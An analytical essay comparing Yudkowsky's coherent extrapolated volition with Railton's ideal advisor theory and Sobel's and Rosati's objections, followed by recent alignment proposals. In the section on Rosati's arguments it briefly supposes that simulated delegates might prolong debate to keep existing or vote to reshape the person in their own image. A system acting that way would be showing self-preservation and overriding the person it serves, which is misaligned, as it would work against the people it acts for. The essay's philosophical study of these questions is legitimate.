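Railton's A+ considers what he would want if he were in A's place. In Fred's story, the Fred who knows where the diamond is skips this step and picks a box, which works because both Freds want the diamond. Taken literally, the definition of CEV makes it a full-information account without the advice, so it is open to the objection about the woman who needs to look up when a film starts. Likewise, a humanity that already knew everything would not want schools. In other passages, however, Yudkowsky imagines the extrapolated selves warning present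 people about things they will regret. There they act as advisors, and the proposal makes more sense if they do so throughout.

Railton and Yudkowsky also improve the person in different ways. Railton idealizes A all at once, changing only what he knows and how well he thinks. Yudkowsky extrapolates in steps from the actual person and keeps track of the distance from that person. He also lets a person's wish to be better change their other desires directly, so Fred's hatred can shrink because Fred wants it to. Railton hoped that the order in which someone learned things would make no difference in the end, but Yudkowsky expects different paths to produce different Freds. He treats the differences as spread, which makes the AI more cautious.

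A+ ranks the options open to A, sometimes with ties, whereas CEV can fail to give an answer. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense, and says the AI must not force people's volitions to agree.

Railton needs his separate account of moral rightness to get from one person's good to a verdict for many. He holds that moral judgement takes a "social point of view", which is impartial and equally concerned with everyone affected. On this account, something is right to the degree that it approaches what it would be rational to approve, under full and vivid information, if everyone's interests counted equally. The theory adds up whatever is non-morally good for each person, not only happiness, and favours the largest total.

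Adding interests up requires comparing them. Railton compares them by asking whether it would matter more to me to have one interest satisfied if I were A, or another satisfied if I were B. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and similar answers. In support, he notes that people already make a weaker version of this comparison when they choose between courses of action that would leave them with different desires. But the fact that people make such comparisons doesn't show that they would agree about them.

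Railton's account and CEV can lead to different decisions about whether to build a reservoir. Suppose building it would benefit sixty people by one unit each, harm ten people by five units each, and leave everyone else unaffected. The gains are 60 and the losses 50, so on Railton's account it is better to build. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, the strong opposition of the ten could stop the AI from acting, unless on reflection they accepted the loss for the sake of the others. Railton's account treats neither option as the default, whereas under CEV the AI does nothing by default when people disagree. This default protects minorities from new harms, but it can also protect a minority that benefits from an existing injustice.

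They also differ over who counts. Railton includes everyone who might be affected. CEV starts from the people alive today, and chimpanzees or future people matter only as far as those people would want them to. Yudkowsky recognizes that if only a fifth of humanity cared about fairness, the rest might adopt a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. The selfish voters would lose nothing by it, and the victims would have no vote. On Railton's account, the victims' interests would count as much as anyone's. Yudkowsky does not build in such a guarantee because it would impose the programmers' morality on humanity. Railton does not face this problem, because he is explaining what makes things right, not designing a machine to enforce it.

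Yudkowsky denies that CEV has any moral authority and says he would have no duty to change his mind if he disagreed with it. But he treats the answer he himself would give after extrapolation as the right one. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page from an online reference work, develops this into an account on which a person's word "right" refers to the result of extrapolating the mind that person has now. A pill that made someone want to kill would therefore not make killing right, just as a pill that made someone miscount apples would not change how many there were. This account is further from Railton's than it first appears, because Railton ties rightness to everyone's interests. It also conflicts with Firth's absolutism, because if two people's extrapolations differ, they mean different things by "right", which Firth designed his ideal observer to avoid.

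### Where the resemblance comes from

The 2004 essay does not mention Firth, Brandt or Railton. Yudkowsky says he began thinking about volition when he read Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. He may have met the philosophers' ideas elsewhere, but the essay gives no evidence that he borrowed from them. He and the philosophers both started from the fact that people want things by mistake, and asking what someone would want if they knew better is a natural response to that.

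In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) described a family of "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, citing Brandt, Railton and Sobel among others. They classified CEV as one of these theories but made no claim about its origins. They hoped that extrapolation would remove contradictions from people's values and bring different people's values closer together, though they listed how far values would converge as an open question. In the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, crazy88 and a co-author then asked whether the objections to ideal advisors also apply to CEV.

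Arbital lists the ideal advisor theories of Railton and the economist John Harsanyi among the "closest antecedents" of extrapolated volition, along with Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but this doesn't establish that the idea came from them. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu explicitly describe their proposed AI as a version of Firth's ideal observer, modified to take account of the user's own principles. Their AI would help a person make moral decisions, whereas an AI following CEV would act on humanity's behalf.

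### The proposal since 2004

Muehlhauser and Helm still described CEV as a possible goal for the first AI able to improve itself to superhuman power. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that he and others last updated in August 2023, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. He argues that the first very advanced AI should carry out limited tasks, and that CEV might be a goal everyone inside a project could accept for their second. He recommends waiting because an AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe, CEV refers back to itself, and phrases such as "know more" are hard to specify without making value judgements.

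The newer summary lists more knowledge, more thorough consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge and self-control. It omits growing up together, which Muehlhauser and Helm singled out as especially vulnerable. This brings the extrapolation of each person closer to Railton's A+.

In a signed note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one version of Bostrom's parliamentary model for combining people's wishes. In the model, delegates vote and trade, and each can use its limited influence on the issues it cares about most. In the version Cederborg criticized, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01.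 This is worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for being left alone. CEV gives weight to strong minority preferences in order to protect people, but in this case that weight would reward a threat.

Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that, in any case, CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to deliberate.

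The constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a related idea, in a passage on the endorsed extrapolation of humanity's moral traditions. This does not show that Anthropic has adopted CEV. Extrapolating traditions differs from what CEV proposes, which is to model every living person's mind and act on whatever their wishes have in common.

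## Do the objections to ideal advisors defeat coherent extrapolated volition?

Sobel's objections may not defeat CEV, because he aimed them at definitions of well-being, and an AI may need much less than a definition. They are still a concern, because an AI following CEV would have to work out what billions of people would want under better conditions. That looks hopeless if even one person's fully informed self can't give coherent advice.

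### Does the advisor have to be infallible?

Sobel found problems with every way an advisor might learn about different lives, including the version with amnesia. But these problems disqualify the advisor only if it must never make a mistake. If some mistakes are acceptable, it may still be a usable judge.

Demanding infallibility would also rule out every other moral theory. If a bomb will destroy a city should a certain computer program ever stop running, a utilitarian may have no way to find out whether evacuating the city would do more good than harm, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Similarly, someone who believes that killing a conscious being is always wrong may not be able to tell whether it is wrong to switch off a computer that claims to be conscious and begs to be left on. People don't reject these theories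 just because their followers sometimes can't know what to do.

This reply works better for a decision procedure than for a definition. There is still a fact about whether evacuation is best when the utilitarian can't tell whether the program will stop. But on the constitutive reading of an ideal advisor theory, there is no fact about a woman's good beyond her advisor's verdict. If the advisor prefers the convent on Monday and the courtroom on Tuesday, the theory doesn't determine what her good is, so neither verdict can be a mistake about it.

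The kind of mistake the advisor makes also matters. Small random errors would rarely lead to disaster. But if the advisor always favoured lives like the one it had lived most recently, consulting it repeatedly would not remove the bias.

### A parliament of possible selves

In their 2012 post, crazy88 and a co-author relied on this difference between a procedure and a definition. They argued that to find where people's extrapolated wishes agree, an AI may first have to extrapolate each individual's wishes, at least in part. They called the result for one person Personal CEV. In 2010, Nick Tarleton had suggested a version in which the AI finishes extrapolating every individual before the extrapolated people negotiate. In Yudkowsky's original version, people grow up together, so the AI never extrapolates anyone in isolation, but it still needs a model of how each person would change.

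A definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, but personal CEV only has to be accurate enough for the first AI to choose a successor under which people would live well. Small errors need not prevent that, just as a carpenter's tape measure can be a millimetre out and still be useful.

The tape measure is inaccurate compared with a length that exists independently of it. Personal CEV would also need an independent standard to be inaccurate. Railton could say that it estimates a person's interests, which depend on facts about that person. Yudkowsky has a harder time identifying a standard, because he treats the result of extrapolation as the right answer. On his view, the AI can misestimate what extrapolation would produce, but Sobel's objections then apply to the extrapolation being estimated. So the appeal to approximation needs a theory of what is being approximated,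 which the post does not supply.

The post's example of Personal CEV adapts Bostrom's parliamentary model. In it, the AI simulates several versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths of development. It gives some of them seats in a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

According to the post, this approach avoids three of Sobel's four objections. The delegates vote and trade to reach a single decision, so their many voices are no longer a problem. Each delegate lives only one life and doesn't need amnesia, so the objections about recovering lost memories and going mad in the process no longer apply. The "better off dead" objection remains, since delegates who have lived excellent lives might still look down on an ordinary one.

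The post also describes some problems with its parliament proposal. No delegate has the experience to compare its own life with all the others. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing delegates at random could produce a parliament of mostly insane delegates. Accurate simulations of people might also be people themselves, with moral claims on whoever runs them.

The first of these admissions undermines part of the verdict. The parliament removes the amnesia but doesn't solve the problem that amnesia was supposed to solve. The former nun and the former lawyer each know the life they lived, but someone still has to compare the two lives.

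### Does voting solve the problem of many voices?

The vote is supposed to make that comparison. Suppose the AI extrapolates one woman from the ages of twenty, forty and sixty, and each extrapolated self gives each of three lives a score out of ten.

| Extrapolated from age | Convent | Courtroom | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 14 |

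If they vote on two lives at a time, the convent beats the courtroom, the courtroom beats the farm, and the farm beats the convent, each by two votes to one, so no life beats both of the others. If the winner of one vote then faces the remaining life, the remaining life always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides how the woman should live.

Adding up the scores favours the courtroom, but the different selves' scores have no common unit, so we can double all of one self's scores without changing what that self prefers. Doubling the scores of the self from age twenty puts the convent first with 24. Doubling those of the self from age sixty instead puts the farm first with 22.

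Trading can help when the selves have several issues to settle. A self who cares a lot about her work and little about where she lives can give up the choice of city in return for support on her career. The selves can make this trade without measuring their feelings on a common scale. But a choice between whole lives leaves less to trade. Two of the selves might agree to divide the woman's years between the courtroom and the farm, but the third could then offer one of them a better deal. The result depends on the voting rules and on what happens if the selves never agree. Cederborg found the same weakness in the version with a random dictator.

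The parliament answers Sobel's objection only if there is some reason to trust its decisions. Always giving an answer is not enough, since a rule that picked the first life in alphabetical order would do that too. A real parliament's decisions deserve trust partly because the voters have a right to a say in their own affairs. Hypothetical selves have no obvious right of this kind, so their votes matter mainly as evidence.

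A majority vote can be good evidence of which option is better. If three voters each have an independent 60% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will pick it about 65% of the time. But the delegates all grew out of the same person and may share her prejudices, so their mistakes would not be independent. The calculation also assumes that one option really is better, which is what the parliament was meant to establish.

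Yudkowsky was less worried. In the comments on the post, he pointed out that his original essay already included a spread of possible outcomes, and he called Bostrom's parliament the best model anyone had offered. He thought the number of voices was limited only by how many the available hardware could model. But the three selves above report their preferences completely and accurately, and a faster computer would not make them agree.

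A better defence is that CEV doesn't need to choose the woman's career. Suppose we add a fourth option, dying of malaria at thirty, and all three selves rank it last. Every reasonable voting rule would then reject it. CEV is supposed to act where wishes agree and hold back where they conflict, so it could prevent malaria without deciding whether she should enter a convent. Sobel's objection is much more damaging to a theory that must determine which life is best for her. How much this helps CEV depends on how many important questions would produce similar agreement, and neither the post nor Yudkowsky's comments give any evidence about that.

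### Computing a volition

Yudkowsky's main reply was that philosophers and AI designers need different things. Telling a programmer to make a chess computer play "good moves" doesn't help. The programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, such as whether a sequence of moves ends in checkmate. A program with unlimited computing power could then search every possible game and play perfectly, and one with less power can approximate that search.

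He saw ideal advisor theories as attractive because they seem to describe something a computer could approximate. An AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, including the decision to drink from a glass of bleach. It then replaces the person's beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. The revised model predicts that the person would turn down the bleach. The AI can also run the model for longer, or give the model accurate knowledge of itself.

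This procedure requires the AI to separate what the person believes from what she values. Yudkowsky conceded that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that correcting one part and running the model forward would not be enough to get coherent advice from it. Imagining the person with infinite knowledge would not be enough either. The chess analogy is also limited, because the rules of chess define winning before anyone writes a program, whereas the designers of CEV must decide what kind of reflection counts as an improvement.

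He also questioned whether having lived a life makes someone the right judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin because it predicts this. He suggested that the AI should evaluate possible futures by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later, rather than simply adopt the desires of everyone he might become.

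This is a good reason to distrust some perspectives that come from experience, but it also rules out some that deserve trust. A man who has never wanted children may come to love his daughter more than anything else, and he could not have predicted this from his earlier values. Both he and the addict have acquired a powerful desire through experience. To tell the two cases apart, the AI needs to know which changes are improvements. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his suggestion mostly moves Sobel's objection into the problem of modelling how a person cares about his future selves, rather than answering it. He also had no good idea how to predict conscious experiences without creating a conscious model.

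### Better off dead

Yudkowsky said more about the objection that the post left open. People often judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and in experiments losses typically weigh about twice as much as gains of the same size. An advisor used to a magnificent life could therefore see an ordinary one as a terrible loss.

Suppose the advisor's life is worth 90, an ordinary life is worth 50 and death is worth 0. Measured from 90, the ordinary life is a loss of 40, which feels like −80 if losses count double. If the advisor scores death as 0 because the dead feel nothing, death looks better than the ordinary life. This is a mistake, because the advisor has measured the ordinary life against its own but has not done the same with death. Measured from 90, death is a loss of 90, which feels like −180.

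Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have to remove this sort of inconsistency anyway, because judgements that shift with the starting point can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The AI would convert these into consistent judgements of outcomes. It would then give the extrapolated self an accurate model of the original person, to predict what she would feel. She would experience a modest improvement in her life as a gain, however small it seemed to the extrapolated self.

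This is a convincing answer to the distortion Sobel describes, but how much else the correction should remove is less clear. A pianist who loses a hand may care about the loss itself, not only about how pleasant her remaining years will be. An AI that treated every comparison with the past as a bias would misjudge what she cares about. Still, the correction shows that "better off dead" is a problem with particular ways of building the advisor, which a designer could try to avoid.

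### What remains of Rosati's arguments

The post does not examine Rosati's arguments, one of which was that an advisor able to appreciate very different lives might have no settled character of its own. The parliament is a good answer to this objection because each delegate can keep one character, so the AI never needs a single mind that appreciates both attentive friendship and stubborn obtuseness. But then no delegate fully understands both sides of the choice, which brings back the problem of many voices.

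Her other argument, about why a person should care what their improved self wants, is more serious for CEV than for a theory of well-being. The tactless woman can ignore a philosopher's account of what her empathetic self would want for her, but she may not be able to ignore a very powerful AI that acts on it.

Yudkowsky's proposal partly protects against this. It counts her own wish to be a better person, and it gives less weight to wishes that would be hard to explain to her. She may welcome the result if she already wants to be kinder. Otherwise, a parliament of kinder versions of her has no more authority than one of them would. The delegates might not even act in her interests. They could prolong the debate to stay in existence, or vote to make her as much like themselves as possible.

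The delegates may not need authority if they serve only as evidence, just as a doctor can tell that a patient is dehydrated without sharing her values. This reply works when the woman already wants to be well and the delegates know how she can get there. But when a delegate wants something only because extrapolation has changed its character, its vote is evidence of what she would want after that change, and she can still ask why that should matter to her now.

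### Which extrapolation?

Even if a parliament could reach a stable decision, its designers would have to choose which versions of the person to create. One version might spend a year alone with a library, and another might spend a century arguing with copies of itself. If they end up wanting different things, the designers need a reason to prefer one way of idealizing the person. On the constitutive reading, they can't choose the one that correctly identifies the person's good, because the idealization is supposed to determine what that good is.

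Full information may not settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. A woman torn between loyalty to her family and a life of her own might know every consequence of staying and leaving and still be torn. Requiring empathy or calm as well might settle it, but the designers would then be assuming that people make such decisions better when they are empathetic or calm, and the standard would lose the neutrality that full information seems to have.

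They could use the method that the person herself prefers. But she may have no settled preference, and her current opinion about how to reflect could be as mistaken as any of her other opinions. Asking which method she would choose after reflection doesn't help until someone specifies the kind of reflection. It also isn't enough that a method produces people who approve of it, since a cult can turn recruits into members who sincerely believe that joining helped them see the truth.

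CEV is meant to handle this by extrapolating people's wishes in the way they want them extrapolated. That lets people correct a flawed procedure, but the programmers still have to choose the first one, and its flaws may affect which corrections people want.

One reply is that most sensible methods may reach similar conclusions, in which case the choice between them hardly matters. This is possible, but someone would have to show it. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that very different methods would all reject a life of constant pain, even if they disagree about careers. That much agreement would be enough for an AI that mainly prevents disasters.

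Another option is to extrapolate in small steps, with each improved version of a person choosing the next improvement. This is more attractive than a single leap to an unrecognizable mind, but the original person might still reject the final version even if she and each later version approved the next step. If every version would accept 95% of its successor's values, ten steps could leave only about 60% that the original person would accept. She could stop earlier, but where to stop is a choice about who to be, and her extrapolated selves can only advise her on it.

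### Keeping the criticism without the endpoint

Researchers in several 2026 papers share Yudkowsky's distrust of current preferences but don't treat the judgment of an extrapolated humanity as final. Kazeev and Phan (2026) challenge CEV most directly. In *Position*, they argue that people say they want honesty but reward AI systems for flattery. They welcome CEV's move away from such preferences but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If idealized humanity approved of well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people.

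Instead, Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to pursue competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These limits would hold whatever people wanted, and an AI would refuse to help if it couldn't do so without breaking them. Within the limits, it would adapt to people's different values. Kazeev and Phan defend the limits by arguing that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help with almost any goal, and they note that extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence.

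Developers can test an AI for factual accuracy today, which is an advantage over CEV. But the floor leaves most of the original question open, including whether the convent or the farm is better for the woman. It may also permit more than its proponents intend. They say their commitments would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, yet a government could enforce segregation openly and predictably, and it isn't obvious which part of the floor that would violate.

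Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, count CEV among the forerunners of their proposal. They want AI to support human flourishing, but they don't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. They propose instead that users and communities decide what flourishing means for them, under many separate centres of oversight. Someone could choose an AI that simply follows instructions, or one that helps them live up to their longer-term goals.

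This meets Rosati's demand that the advice connect with what a person cares about. But the actual person makes the choice, with all the confusions that led philosophers to idealize. A gambler, for example, might pick an assistant that never mentions gambling. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want an AI that simply obeys them. They also focus mostly on AI systems that people use now, whereas Yudkowsky was asking what an AI that shapes the whole future should do.

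Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, appeal to a person's actual later self instead of an extrapolated one. They argue that AI systems inevitably change what people want, so treating preferences as a fixed target is a mistake. In their model, a person's preferences at each moment depend partly on what the AI did before. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within certain limits. One limit is on conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values. Another requires that the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end, stay below a set level.

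Judging by an actual later self avoids having to invent a perfect one. But the AI helps shape that later self, so it could pass the test by making the person easy to please. In Yudkowsky's heroin case, for example, the addict endorses the heroin. Kanwal and Tran therefore want limits on manipulation as well, which require some standard for telling manipulation from legitimate influence. To stay within those limits, the AI must predict what the person will later endorse, so it still has to extrapolate, though only along the lives it might actually bring about.

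Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, abandons the idea of a final target. He argues that human values conflict and change over time, partly because of AI. In his view, using a fair process to choose the principles for AI to follow only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The parliament has the same problem, because its verdict depends on who gets a seat and how they vote.

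Großmann recommends continually monitoring how AI affects society, repeatedly reassessing which uses to restrict, and making institutions more resilient, rather than working out what AI should ultimately aim for. Societies can do this without agreeing on what everyone would ultimately want. They still need to decide which effects count as harm, and they can be wrong about that too. But they make those decisions one at a time and can reverse many of them, whereas a mistake in an all-powerful AI's first instructions could be permanent.
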